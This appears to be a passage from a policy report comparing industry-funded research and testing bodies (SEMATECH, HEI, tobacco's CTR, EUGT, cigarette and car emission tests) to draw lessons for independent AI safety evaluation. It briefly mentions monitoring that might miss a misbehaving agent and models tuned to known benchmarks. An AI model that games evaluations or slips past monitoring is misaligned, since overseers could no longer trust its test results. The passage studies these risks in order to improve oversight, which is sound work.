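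Requiring independence makes the shortage of testers worse, because many experienced testers have worked for a developer or hold shares in one. Excluding everyone with recent industry experience would remove some of the best candidates, while a looser rule would let in people with a personal stake in the results. Ball suggests making staff sell their holdings, keeping recent industry employees off the boards of licensed bodies and capping the share of staff who come from industry. These are reasonable compromises, although none deals with friendships or the hope of a future job.

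A more serious objection is that testers depend on developers' goodwill, and changing who pays doesn't fix that. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but it still needs developers to give it access. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British government institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The institute is publicly funded, but it had no more power to insist than a small non-profit would have had.

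A legal right of access would fix much of this. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a neutral arbitrator make the final decision on what a developer must hand over. In the meantime, an industry body such as SAFA could make access a condition of membership, so that no developer could end an evaluation on its own. This would improve on separate contracts, though the members could still collectively change the condition.

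Evaluators can also be captured without being paid or threatened. Kalkar and colleagues cite a finding by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, that many evaluators share social circles and ideas about risk with the people they evaluate. Such an evaluator may test carefully for the dangers its friends at the laboratories worry about and never think to look for others. Sacks has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's funding rule addresses the concern about money but can't resolve the one about staff.

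Adding more bodies doesn't remove the problem, because they can be captured too. The rating agencies that Gomez criticised had a government designation. Fathom designed a framework for IVOs and helped draft the language of the FRONTIER Act, so some of the people best placed to check the new system will also have helped design it. Kalkar and colleagues would divide the work so that no one body writes the rules, applies them and judges its own performance. A developer would then have to influence several bodies at once to get a lenient result. But many of those bodies don't exist yet, and they would have to recruit from the same small group of experts.

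## Has joint industry research produced results that outsiders could trust?

Several older industries have paid for joint research, and the results range from respected science to public relations. This section compares four research bodies by who paid, who set the questions, who chose the researchers, who controlled publication, and what the research produced. SEMATECH was a consortium of American chip makers. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) studies air pollution with money from vehicle makers and the US government. American cigarette companies paid for the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR), and German car makers paid for a research group called EUGT.

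### SEMATECH and whether pooling works at all

In 1987, 14 American companies formed SEMATECH to research chip manufacturing together, after Japanese chip makers had quickly gained market share in the early 1980s. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that the Defense Department paid just under half of SEMATECH's budget of roughly $200 million a year. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff, for between six and 30 months each. The companies that funded the research therefore did much of it themselves, and the larger ones reputedly had more say over its direction.

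Members also got the results first. Initially, an equipment maker that developed a product with SEMATECH's help couldn't sell it to non-members for a year, and only members could use SEMATECH's own discoveries for the first two years. Outsiders objected strongly, and SEMATECH dropped both rules, though members could still get new equipment six to nine months early. Small companies also faced proportionally higher fees. A company with $50 million in chip sales would have paid 2% of that amount, while one with $5 billion would have paid 0.3%. Executives at smaller firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they couldn't afford the dues or spare their best engineers to work at SEMATECH. Critics' charge that SAFA is exclusionary therefore has a precedent in a consortium that many people consider a success.

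Irwin and Klenow wanted to know whether joining SEMATECH changed how much a company spent on research. They collected accounts from 71 American companies whose main business was semiconductors, covering 1970 to 1993. Only six of SEMATECH's 14 members were in this group. They then estimated an equation of the form

research share of sales = *a* × membership + *b* × last year's share + company, year and age effects

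The company effects account for lasting differences between firms, and the year effects account for changes that affect the whole industry, so *a* measures the change in members' spending relative to that of other firms. In most of the estimates, this is a fall of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points.

Irwin and Klenow converted this into dollars using a fall of 1.4 percentage points in research spending as a share of sales. In 1991 the members in their sample had sales of $20.7 billion and spent 10.6% of that, or $2.2 billion, on research. On this estimate, they would have spent 12%, or $2.5 billion, without SEMATECH, a difference of about $300 million a year.

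The drop in spending could be good or bad. Suppose 14 companies each plan to spend $10 million on the same experiment. If they run it once and share the result, they save $130 million and learn just as much. But if each company drops a useful $10 million project because it expects the others to do the work, and nobody does, spending falls by $140 million and the industry knows less. The companies' accounts would look almost the same in both cases.

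Irwin and Klenow favoured the "sharing" hypothesis, that members had stopped duplicating one another's work, over a "commitment" hypothesis, under which a consortium gets its members to spend more on research that also helps their rivals. A fall in spending fits sharing better than commitment, but it doesn't rule out that members simply did less research. Productivity might have helped to settle this, since companies that skip useful research should eventually fall behind, but Irwin and Klenow's estimates were too imprecise to be informative. They also polled all 14 current and past members and got five replies. Three companies said SEMATECH hadn't changed their total research spending, and two said it had let them spend less by making their research more efficient.

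The $300 million figure is shaky. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, obtained some of the original data and couldn't reproduce many of the published results. One estimate, a fall of 1.04 points, should have been a fall of 0.01. They did reproduce an estimate that gave larger companies more weight, a fall of 1.53 points. Twelve of the 71 companies weren't directly involved in making semiconductors. Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and five more years of data, but the estimates became less precise.

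They also disputed what a fall in spending could show. Companies that plan their research together may sensibly decide to spend less if little of each company's work would have benefited the others. Sharing can also raise spending. If two companies split the cost of the early stages of a project, each may be able to afford a later stage it would otherwise have abandoned. Flamm and Wang concluded that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, but that the reduction was not evidence about the quality of the research.

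The members' later behaviour is better evidence of whether the research was worthwhile. Three companies left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had shifted from developing advanced manufacturing processes to giving grants to equipment makers. But when the government subsidy ended in 1996, the remaining members kept SEMATECH going and paid in more than before, which they would be unlikely to have done if the research were worthless.

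Pooled research can work even when the sponsors control nearly everything. But SEMATECH's sponsors were also the main users of its results. If it recommended a bad machine, they would find out in their own factories and lose money. Safety research is different because many who rely on it are outsiders, and a sponsor may gain from a mistake that makes its product look safe.

### The Health Effects Institute

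The Health Effects Institute (HEI) grew out of a dispute between vehicle companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 1977 the Clean Air Act began to require the companies to test the health effects of their emissions, and each side's studies mostly served to defend its own position. Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, called this "dueling, defensive science". Greenbaum was HEI's president, so he had an interest in describing it favorably, but HEI's basic structure is a matter of public record. The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives agreed that they needed research both sides could believe, and HEI opened in 1980.

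The EPA and the vehicle industry typically each pay about half of HEI's core costs. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) reports a $25 million agency grant for 2015 to 2020. Having many industry funders also makes HEI less dependent on any one company. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a report that Congress requested on HEI's structure and credibility, counted 24 manufacturers among the funders, and by 2000 there were 28. If 28 companies split half the budget equally, one withdrawal would cost HEI less than 2% of its income, compared with a third for a body with three equal sponsors.

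HEI gives its sponsors a say at the beginning and very little afterwards. The EPA's head and the main industry sponsors must both agree to the members of its board. The board then appoints two scientific committees without asking the sponsors. Health Effects Institute's *HEI's Research and Review Processes* describes how they divide the work:

- The Research Committee consults sponsors and others about priorities, invites applications from scientists, recommends studies to the board and oversees them until the researchers submit a final report.
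- The Review Committee takes no part in choosing or overseeing a study. It examines the final report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses.

HEI publishes the report and the commentary together, whether or not the sponsors like the findings. It has two committees because people who chose a study and worked on it for years have a reason to think well of it. HEI's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2017) allows sponsors' employees to sit on some advisory committees, but only those with no role in selecting, overseeing or reviewing studies.

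HEI also takes no position on policy. It may report that a pollutant raises the death rate, but the EPA decides how much of the pollutant to allow. According to Greenbaum, the board worried that if HEI recommended a limit, people would read its later findings as a defence of that recommendation.

Sponsors can still influence HEI in two ways. They can try to talk the Research Committee out of studying a subject, so that they don't need to interfere with any particular study. The vehicle industry could also badly damage HEI by leaving as a group, since the funding comes up for renewal every five years. The EPA's co-sponsorship offers some protection against both, because the EPA can press for subjects the companies would rather avoid and would still fund HEI if they left.

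### Rechecking the air-pollution studies

HEI's best-known test was a reanalysis of two studies it had not commissioned. The Harvard Six Cities study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The American Cancer Society study, which covered 552,138 adults, found a 17% difference between the most and least polluted areas. In 1997 the EPA used both studies to justify new limits on fine particles. Industry and members of Congress wanted independent analysts to see the data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked HEI to organise the reanalysis and gave it full access to the data.

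The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes in detail how the institute chose the people involved. Its board appointed nine experts to oversee the work and excluded anyone who had been affiliated with the original studies. But the panel included two people who had published criticisms of this kind of research, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal. Another critic, Frederick Lipfert, sat on a separate advisory board alongside people from Mobil, the EPA and the United Auto Workers union.

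Thirteen teams applied to do the analysis. The panel checked the best-qualified teams for three kinds of conflict of interest: research meant to support one side in the dispute over the limits, close ties to the original researchers, and a role in writing the EPA's scientific case. It chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. HEI presented the analysis plan for public comment.

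Krewski's team first checked the data and repeated the original calculations. It found a relative risk of death of 1.28 for the Six Cities study, compared with 1.26 in the original, and 1.18 for the Cancer Society study, compared with 1.17. A relative risk of 1.28 means the death rate was 28% higher in the most polluted city.

The team then tested whether the result held up under other analyses. Adding factors the original researchers had left out, such as physical activity and marital status, barely changed the findings. The association dropped substantially, but remained statistically significant, when the team allowed for the fall in particle levels in the six cities over the years. In the Cancer Society data, the link with fine particles weakened when the team took account of sulphur dioxide or of similarities between neighbouring cities. The report concluded that more than one pollutant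 might be responsible for the extra deaths. The findings were probably not what the vehicle industry wanted, but they included real uncertainties that it could cite in later arguments.

Industry did pay for science that went against it, as people often say, but that account leaves out who else had a stake in the findings. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality’s critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* points out that the Six Cities findings were costly to the operators of fossil-fuel power plants. Vehicle makers, who paid half of HEI's budget, also had reason to fear stricter limits on particles, but they had less to lose than if the studies had been about exhaust alone. The EPA, which paid the other half, had based its new limits partly on these studies and would have been embarrassed if they had not held up, so either result would have pleased one of HEI's sponsors.

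HEI's later record makes it harder to attribute the result to luck. In 2009 it published a longer analysis of the Cancer Society data, which suggested that deaths from heart disease linked to fine particles might be much higher than scientists had thought (DieselNet, *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution*, 2009). A later study of 68.5 million older Americans found an increased risk of death even where the air already met US limits (RNRF, *New U.S. Study Reports Health Effects at Air Pollution Levels Below*). Vehicle makers kept funding HEI even though they had nothing obvious to gain from either finding.

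### The Council for Tobacco Research

By late 1953, at least five published studies had examined the link between smoking and lung cancer in human populations, and others had found cancer-causing substances in tobacco smoke. The cigarette companies responded by founding the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which they later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research.

CTR's stated structure was much like HEI's. It had a scientific director and an advisory board of scientists who selected the grants. It also promised grant holders "complete scientific freedom", according to *Council for Tobacco Research*, an entry in SourceWatch, a wiki highly critical of the industry. CTR's description of itself would have given outsiders little reason to trust it less than HEI.

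In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled for the US government in its case against the tobacco companies. The Center for Public Integrity's *Philip Morris uses chemical industry consultants to perpetuate light cigarette myth* reports that she heard 84 witnesses, examined tens of thousands of exhibits and wrote a 1,652-page opinion. She concluded that the companies had sold a lethal product "with zeal, with deception". She found that they had set up the research committee as a sophisticated form of public relations, to reassure smokers and create controversy about evidence that scientists already found convincing. They kept to this strategy for about half a century.

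CTR also funded research through what it called "special projects". In its proposed findings for the case, the U.S. Department of Justice (2003) alleged that lawyers recommended and administered these projects, and that seven tobacco companies, including Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, approved the lawyers' recommendations. These were allegations, not rulings, but the purpose of the arrangement they describe is obvious, because a lawyer who defends a company against sick smokers will look for research that helps the defence and can decline to continue a project that doesn't.

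The ordinary grants are more instructive because they could serve the companies even if nobody interfered with the scientists. Suppose a sponsor pays an honest researcher to study whether heredity affects the risk of lung cancer, and she publishes a sound study showing that it does. The sponsor can tell the public that lung cancer has many causes and that scientists are still investigating them. Both statements are true, but neither helps a smoker decide whether to stop. A sponsor that promises scientific freedom can therefore still benefit by choosing which questions to fund. SourceWatch similarly argues that CTR didn't need to interfere with research if it chose friendly scientists who depended on its grants.

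An AI consortium could do the same thing without anyone being dishonest. It could fund excellent research on how users trick models into giving forbidden answers, and none on whether the members' own monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent. Readers would then be misled about where the danger lay, even though every paper was sound.

### EUGT

Volkswagen, Daimler and BMW provided all the funding for the European Research Group on Environment and Health in the Transport Sector (EUGT), which ran from 2007 to 2017, according to DW's *German automakers condemn diesel tests on monkeys* (2018). Hilliard's *German trio face criticism over monkey diesel tests* (2018) also names the parts supplier Bosch as a funder. The companies had a clear interest in the group's findings. Evidence that exhaust was harmless could have helped them keep European tax breaks for diesel fuel, according to Mother Jones'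 *German Automakers Funded Tests That Exposed Humans to Toxic Car Exhaust Pollutants* (2018).

EUGT is notorious for a study it commissioned in 2014 from the Lovelace Respiratory Research Institute in New Mexico. Ten monkeys sat in airtight chambers and breathed diesel exhaust for four hours at a time while watching cartoons. Hilliard reports that the study was meant to prove that the latest diesel cars were much cleaner than older ones and not harmful to health.

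The design made the first of those conclusions likely. BioEdge's *Germany outraged by emissions tests on animals and humans* reports that the monkeys breathed exhaust from a late-model Volkswagen and a 1999 Ford pickup. A new car will probably look clean next to a 15-year-old truck. The comparison can show that diesel engines have improved, but a city deciding whether to restrict diesel cars would learn more from comparing them with a new petrol car or clean air.

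The laboratory never published the study. AutoConnectedCar's *Volkswagen Regrets Gassing Monkeys with Diesel Fumes* (2018) says the research had been compromised by the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company admitted fitting cars with software that made them look less polluting than they were.

EUGT also requested an experiment in which 25 healthy volunteers at a university in Aachen inhaled nitrogen dioxide, one of the gases in diesel exhaust, at various concentrations for several hours (WGBH's *German carmakers test emissions on humans and monkeys* (2018)). Much of the public anger in 2018 was about this experiment and the tests on monkeys. The German government said such tests could not be justified, and Daimler condemned them (BBC's *German shock at car exhaust tests on humans and monkeys*).

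HEI has also exposed volunteers to pollution, in a study that gave ozone to nearly 90 older adults, so that practice is not what made EUGT untrustworthy. But HEI's study answered a question its own scientists had chosen, in a competition the sponsors didn't control, and HEI had to publish whatever it found. Hilliard reports that the three car makers denied direct responsibility for the monkey study and that EUGT was nominally independent. Even if the companies never saw the design, they had created a body that depended on them for all its money and had an interest in pleasing them.

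### What separated the trusted body from the others

| | SEMATECH | HEI | CTR | EUGT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Chip makers, and the US government until 1996 | Vehicle makers and the EPA, about half each | Cigarette companies | German car makers |
| Who set the questions | Members, with more influence for large ones | A scientific committee, after consulting sponsors and others | An advisory board; lawyers for special projects, as the government alleged | EUGT, which commissioned the studies |
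| Who chose the researchers | Members, who lent more than half the technical staff | The same committee, by open competition, with the board's approval | The advisory board; lawyers and companies for special projects, as alleged | EUGT |
| Who controlled publication | SEMATECH, which at first gave members exclusive use | HEI, which publishes all results with a separate review | Grant holders, according to CTR's promise | Unclear; the monkey study never appeared |
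| What came out | Research that members kept paying for without a subsidy | Confirmation of findings that industry had challenged | Material for a public relations defence, as a court found | An unpublished study and a scandal |

Industry money alone can't have ruined CTR and EUGT, because HEI takes it too. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* lists BMW, which also paid for EUGT. A board of scientists and a promise of academic freedom can't alone explain HEI's success, because CTR had both.

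HEI's most unusual feature is that its two main sponsors, the EPA and the vehicle makers, want different things, so each has a reason to object if the other pressures HEI. By contrast, the sponsors of CTR all sold cigarettes, and the sponsors of EUGT all had an interest in diesel. HEI also does not let its sponsors choose its studies, and it publishes every result with an independent review. Each of these rules would probably achieve little without the other, because sponsors could still avoid unwelcome findings by choosing only safe questions or by withholding the results.

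The four cases can't show which of these features is essential. HEI has at least four that CTR's special projects and EUGT appear to have lacked: a sponsor with opposing interests, a selection committee that sponsors don't control, a separate review and a duty to publish. Any one of these, or any combination, could explain why HEI succeeded and the other two failed. The Gujarat experiment is stronger evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the tester, because the researchers assigned factories to the two systems at random.

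These cases are also famous because they ended so well or so badly. Lesser-known bodies built like HEI may have failed, and others built like EUGT may have produced decent research. The quality of the evidence differs too. A court forced the tobacco companies to hand over their internal documents, while much of what outsiders know about HEI's independence comes from HEI. Its published data and reviews make up for some of that, since readers can check the science without trusting the institution.

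Even with those limits, the comparison counts against some designs for an AI body. SAFA, as The Information described it, would have three founding sponsors in the same business and no government partner. None of its funders would gain from a finding that a frontier model was dangerous. Insurers or large corporate customers could fill the role the EPA plays at HEI if they paid a substantial share and had a say in appointing the board.

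SAFA would also have a harder job than HEI, which reports its findings and leaves the legal limit to the EPA. SAFA would both support the testing and write the standards that decide which models need evaluation. Its sponsors would have a second opportunity to influence the outcome, and HEI's rules have not been tested in that role. Sharing jailbreaks and attack data is closer to what SEMATECH did. A developer that receives a useless warning from a rival will soon notice, so the members can probably manage the sharing by themselves.

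## What happened when manufacturers shaped the test: cigarettes and cars

The cigarette companies behind the Council for Tobacco Research and the car makers behind EUGT also sold products that laboratories tested by a fixed, official method. In both industries, the official results became a poor guide to what happened when people used the product. Tobacco companies had a large part in writing the international cigarette test, while governments wrote the car test, so comparing the two gives some idea of how much it helps when governments write the test.

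### The smoking machine

Laboratories measure a cigarette's tar, the particle residue in its smoke, by having a machine smoke the cigarette. On the usual settings, the machine takes a two-second, 35 ml puff once a minute until the cigarette burns down to a set length. A filter pad collects the particles. Americans knew this procedure as the Cambridge Filter Method or the "FTC method", after the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising.

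In 1966 the FTC told cigarette companies that they could generally advertise tar and nicotine figures if they used this method and made no claims about health. The FTC later explained in the Federal Register (2008) that no machine could smoke the way people do, so it had settled for numbers that would let smokers compare brands. Most health officials in 1966 believed that lower-tar cigarettes were less likely to cause lung cancer.

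Manufacturers could lower the measured tar by putting small holes in the filter, which let in fresh air and diluted the smoke. David Burns, who edited a government review of these cigarettes, explained in CancerNetwork that the machine drew in a lot of air and little smoke, while people who drew hard got far more smoke. The holes were also where smokers could cover them with their lips or fingers. Burns said this was "the perfect cigarette" for the industry because a company could advertise less tar and still deliver a satisfying dose of nicotine.

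If fresh air makes up half of each puff the machine takes, the machine draws 17.5 ml of smoke a minute. Someone who covers the holes and takes a 55 ml puff every 30 seconds draws 110 ml a minute, about six times as much. The share of air is invented, but the covered holes, puff size and timing come from an "intense" machine test that ISO published in 2018. *Analysis of six aromatic amines in the mainstream smoke of tobacco products* used that test alongside the ordinary one. The difference per cigarette would be smaller, because a cigarette smoked that hard burns down sooner.

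Smokers want a certain amount of nicotine, so with a low-rated cigarette they take bigger, deeper or more frequent puffs, which researchers call compensation. The FTC noted in July 2008 that changes in cigarette design over the years had made compensation easier.

Burns's review, the National Cancer Institute's *Monograph 13*, appeared in 2001, after the US health secretary asked for an assessment of how machine readings related to disease. Tar readings had fallen dramatically by then, but the expert panel concluded that the evidence, including the pattern of deaths from smoking, showed no public health benefit from 50 years of changes in cigarette design. Deaths are much better evidence than machine readings, but they take decades to accumulate, and until then smokers had only the readings to rely on.

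### How the cigarette test survived

The international version of the test came from ISO. In *Whose Standard Is It, Anyway?* (2001), Stella Bialous and Derek Yach found from the tobacco industry's internal documents that the industry, working through a research association called CORESTA, had a major role in producing the evidence and recommended methods that ISO later turned into standards, including the one for tar and nicotine. They concluded that nobody should base a health claim on ISO's tobacco standards. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, a review of how companies influence medical research, adds that the industry tried to influence which machines laboratories used.

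CORESTA remained a place for the companies to discuss the science. Robinson, Stiles and colleagues (2002) were working for R.J. Reynolds when they responded to Monograph 13 in *Does smoking of ultra-low 'tar' cigarettes result in reduced intake*, which they presented at a CORESTA congress. An AI consortium that submitted its test methods to ISO would follow a similar route, and a standards committee with few outside experts might find it hard to disagree with the consortium.

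In the United States, the FTC began to doubt its own guidance well before it acted. In 1994 it asked the National Cancer Institute to convene experts on the test, and in 1997 it proposed changes based on their advice. The cigarette companies wanted to keep the existing method. Public health agencies also asked the FTC to wait, in their case for a broader scientific review, so the industry was not responsible for all of the delay.

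In 2008 the FTC proposed withdrawing the guidance. It received 36 comments, of which 27 supported the proposal and seven opposed it, including comments from all four major American cigarette manufacturers. The manufacturers argued that smokers would be confused without the familiar numbers, and Philip Morris warned of a "tar derby" in which each company would choose its own way of measuring. This is the usual argument for a common standard and has some merit, but a common standard lets customers compare products only if its numbers have some relation to what they are buying.

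Some manufacturers also said the FTC should wait because Congress might soon give the Food and Drug Administration authority over cigarettes. The FTC replied that legislators had introduced such bills every year for more than a decade and that most tobacco manufacturers had opposed them. It withdrew the guidance in November 2008. Companies could still publish tar figures that weren't misleading, but could no longer suggest that the FTC endorsed the method. The FTC had no better test to offer, because scientists hadn't agreed on one.

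One commissioner, Jon Leibowitz, pointed out in a statement published with the Federal Register notice that the companies' own research had indicated decades earlier that cigarettes with lower readings didn't reduce the amount of smoke people took in. The companies never gave that research to the FTC. Judge Kessler likewise found that they hadn't told regulators or health officials all they knew about compensation. The FTC was therefore relying on a test that the manufacturers had more reason to doubt than it did.

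### The European car test

European governments measured a car's fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions with a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle. The car ran on rollers for 20 minutes through a set pattern of speeds, covering about six miles. Regulators last amended the cycle in the 1990s. In 2009 the European Union began to set mandatory limits on the average emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, with penalties for exceeding them, and used this test to judge compliance.

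The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, compared the official figures with what cars did on the road. For each car it calculated

gap = (real emissions − official emissions) / official emissions

so a car with an official figure of 100 grams per kilometre and real emissions of 139 has a gap of 39%. Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, combined 15 sources covering about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. They included drivers' fuel logs, company fuel cards and magazine road tests. The average gap grew from about 8% for cars from 2001 to 39% for those from 2017, and it rose in every source, although it levelled off after 2015.

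Official average emissions from new cars fell by 51 grams per kilometre over those years, from 170 to 119. Using logs from Spritmonitor.de, a website where German drivers record their fuel use, Tietge and colleagues estimated that real emissions fell by only 19 grams, from 182 to 163. More than 60% of the official improvement therefore appeared only in laboratory tests. They also estimated that a typical buyer spent about €400 a year more on fuel than expected.

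Much of the gap came from flexibility in the test. Manufacturers supplied the figures used to set the laboratory rollers, which had to imitate the air and tyre resistance a car would meet on the road. Independent organisations measured higher resistance. One study attributed more than a third of the gap to this difference, and another attributed more than half to tolerances and other leeway in the laboratory procedure. These estimates may overlap, so adding them could count part of the gap twice.

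Other causes of the gap were more innocent. Technicians switched off air conditioning and entertainment systems for the test, and more and more cars had them. But changes in how people drove could not explain why the gap grew. The gap also tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model, as one would expect if engineers were designing for the test.

Governments wrote the procedure and set the limits, but that didn't prevent any of this. Manufacturers still measured their own cars and supplied some of the inputs. A government test doesn't have to fail, though. In a 2017 press release, reprinted by Brave New Europe as *ICCT*, the ICCT said the fuel figures given to American car buyers were very close to average real consumption.

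### Defeat devices

Manufacturers could do much of this legally, but the defeat devices that American regulators exposed in September 2015 were illegal. Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise a laboratory test and turn their pollution controls fully on. On the road, the software turned the controls down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. The Volkswagen case was separate from the emissions-cleaning agreement among German car makers that the European Commission punished as a cartel.

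The two practices call for different remedies. A car optimised for a gentle test will do worse in a more demanding one, so a better laboratory test reduces the gap. But a manufacturer whose software can recognise a test could probably rewrite it to recognise the new one too. Researchers caught Volkswagen by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads. e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds* credits the ICCT with helping to uncover the scandal.

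### What the new test and road checks changed

In September 2017, the European Union began replacing the old cycle with the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). CleanTechnica's *European Commission Data Reveals WLTP Standard Is Deeply Flawed* (2024) describes a 30-minute test over 14 miles, with fewer stops, higher average speeds and harder acceleration. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, compared official figures with Spritmonitor.de logs for cars first registered in 2018, when both tests were in use. The average gap was 30% under the old test and about 8% under the new one.

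The gap between real fuel use and the official figure then started to grow again, reaching 12% for cars from 2023. The ICCT's Peter Mock had warned in 2017 that the new test had loopholes of its own, and had called for a limit on the gap (CleanTechnica, 2017).

Since 2021, new cars in the European Union have had to carry a meter that records how much fuel they burn. The earlier figures for the new test came from German drivers who chose to log their fuel on a website, and who may well differ from other drivers. The meters showed a larger gap, 18% for cars from 2021 and 19% for those from 2023. Díaz and colleagues think this is partly because the meter data include more company cars, whose drivers have less reason to save fuel.

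| Cars first registered in | Official test | Source of real figures | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | 15 combined sources | 8% |
| 2017 | Old | 15 combined sources | 39% |
| 2018 | Old | Spritmonitor.de | 30% |
| 2018 | New | Spritmonitor.de | 8% |
| 2023 | New | Spritmonitor.de | 12% |
| 2023 | New | Fuel meters | 19% |
| 2023, plug-in hybrids only | New | Fuel meters | 401% |

Plug-in hybrids, which run on both a charged battery and an engine, have a much larger gap because their official figure depends on an assumption about how people use them. For example, a plug-in hybrid might emit 160 grams per kilometre on petrol and nothing on battery power. If the test assumes that drivers cover 85% of their distance on the battery, the official figure is 24 grams. If they actually cover 40%, the true figure is 96 grams, four times as much, even if the car and the laboratory measurements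 are faultless.

Plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted an average of 145 grams in real use, against an official 24, according to Transport and Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*. Transport and Environment campaigns for cleaner transport, but its data come from the meters in 220,000 cars. The European Union planned to correct the official assumption about battery use in 2025 and again in 2027. The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* reports that car makers want the second correction cancelled.

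The European Union went further for nitrogen oxides and made road tests part of the approval process. These tests limit what a car may emit and became mandatory for most new cars after September 2019. Manufacturers therefore can't get a car approved on laboratory results alone, which makes software like Volkswagen's much less useful.

Carbon dioxide limits still depend on official laboratory figures, although the European Commission notes that national authorities must now check those figures by testing cars already on the road. The European Union has not decided how it might adjust manufacturers' targets when real emissions diverge from official ones. Between 2018 and 2023, official average emissions from new cars fell by 28% and estimated real emissions by 15%. Díaz and colleagues attribute nearly all of the real reduction to sales of electric cars. Excluding zero-emission cars, the official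 average fell by 16% and the estimated real average by 1%.

### Why a known test becomes a design target

Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, roughly the idea that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. The cigarette and car tests were both easy to aim at because manufacturers knew the exact test conditions years in advance and controlled the design of their products.

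Suppose a car maker has to cut its official emissions by 20 grams per kilometre. A real cut costs €50 per gram on each car. A cut that shows up only in the laboratory costs €10 per gram, but at most 12 grams can be cut this way. A company that makes only real cuts spends €1,000 per car. One that makes as many laboratory-only cuts as it can spends €120 on the first 12 grams and €400 on the other 8, or €520 in total. The first company has to charge more or earn less, so competition pushes manufacturers towards laboratory-only cuts. Tietge and colleagues likewise say that the old test penalised manufacturers that reported realistic values.

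Once companies have designed products around a test, changing it costs them money. A cigarette brand sold on its low tar figure could lose its selling point, and a car maker that had just met its target might suddenly miss it. Companies may therefore resist closing a gap between test results and real-world results even if they didn't plan it. This is a stronger reason to worry about industry control than the chance that a company will write a dishonest test at the start, because companies have a reason to defend even a fair test after it has stopped working.

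Regulators have good reasons to keep a test fixed. The FTC wanted smokers to be able to compare brands, and the controlled conditions of the European test made its results reproducible. A test that changes every year makes it hard to tell whether products are improving. The fuel meters let regulators keep the official test the same for several years while someone else tracks how far its results have drifted from actual fuel use.

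An AI consortium would face the same choice with a published benchmark. Its members would know the tasks when they trained new models, and would then vote on when to replace those tasks. Anthropic retired a prompt-injection benchmark on its own initiative, but by then the benchmark no longer distinguished between its models. A consortium would find it harder to drop a test that still made its members look better than their rivals, or better than they were. An outside body with access to records of real use could at least show members how their models' behavior in use differed from their benchmark results.

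### Sponsorship and results in medicine

Notorious cases like cigarettes and diesel cars can't show how often a sponsor's interest affects a result. Medicine has better evidence because researchers have compared thousands of drug and device studies according to who paid for them. Andreas Lundh and colleagues pooled these comparisons in *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), a systematic review for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. They included 75 papers, each examining a set of studies.

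Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were more likely to find that a treatment worked, with a risk ratio of 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If 50 out of 100 independently funded studies had favourable results, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also more likely to draw favourable conclusions, with a risk ratio of 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51). Their conclusions agreed with their results less often, which suggests that some authors described their findings more favourably than the data supported. The estimate for harmful side effects was too uncertain to be useful, with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93.

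None of this shows that sponsorship caused the difference. A company may pay for a large trial only when earlier work suggests that the drug is effective, so its studies should succeed more often. It may also compare its drug with a weak alternative, much as EUGT compared a new diesel car with an old pickup truck, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Any of these practices would raise the same ratio, though only the first is harmless. Lundh and colleagues looked for the usual signs of poor method, such as flaws in how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and didn't find more of them in the sponsored studies. The sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment.

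That result suggests that checking whether a study followed good procedure may not remove a sponsor's influence, because a carefully run trial can still be designed around a question that favors the sponsor. Measuring how much of the difference sponsorship itself causes would require assigning studies to sponsors at random, as the researchers in Gujarat did with factories and auditors, and drug companies are unlikely to agree to that.

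## Does a developer's role in AI testing change the results?

Medical researchers can compare thousands of sponsored and independent trials, but the evidence on AI consists of a few well-documented cases and some recent studies. Most of the cases concern capability tests, which measure how well a model writes code, solves mathematical problems or pleases its users, and developers want high scores on them. Safety tests measure how often a model does something harmful, or whether it could, so developers usually want low scores. A trick that raises a capability score may not improve a safety result, and may even make it look worse, so evidence about one kind of test is only indirect evidence about the other.

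### AILuminate, a safety test with developers inside

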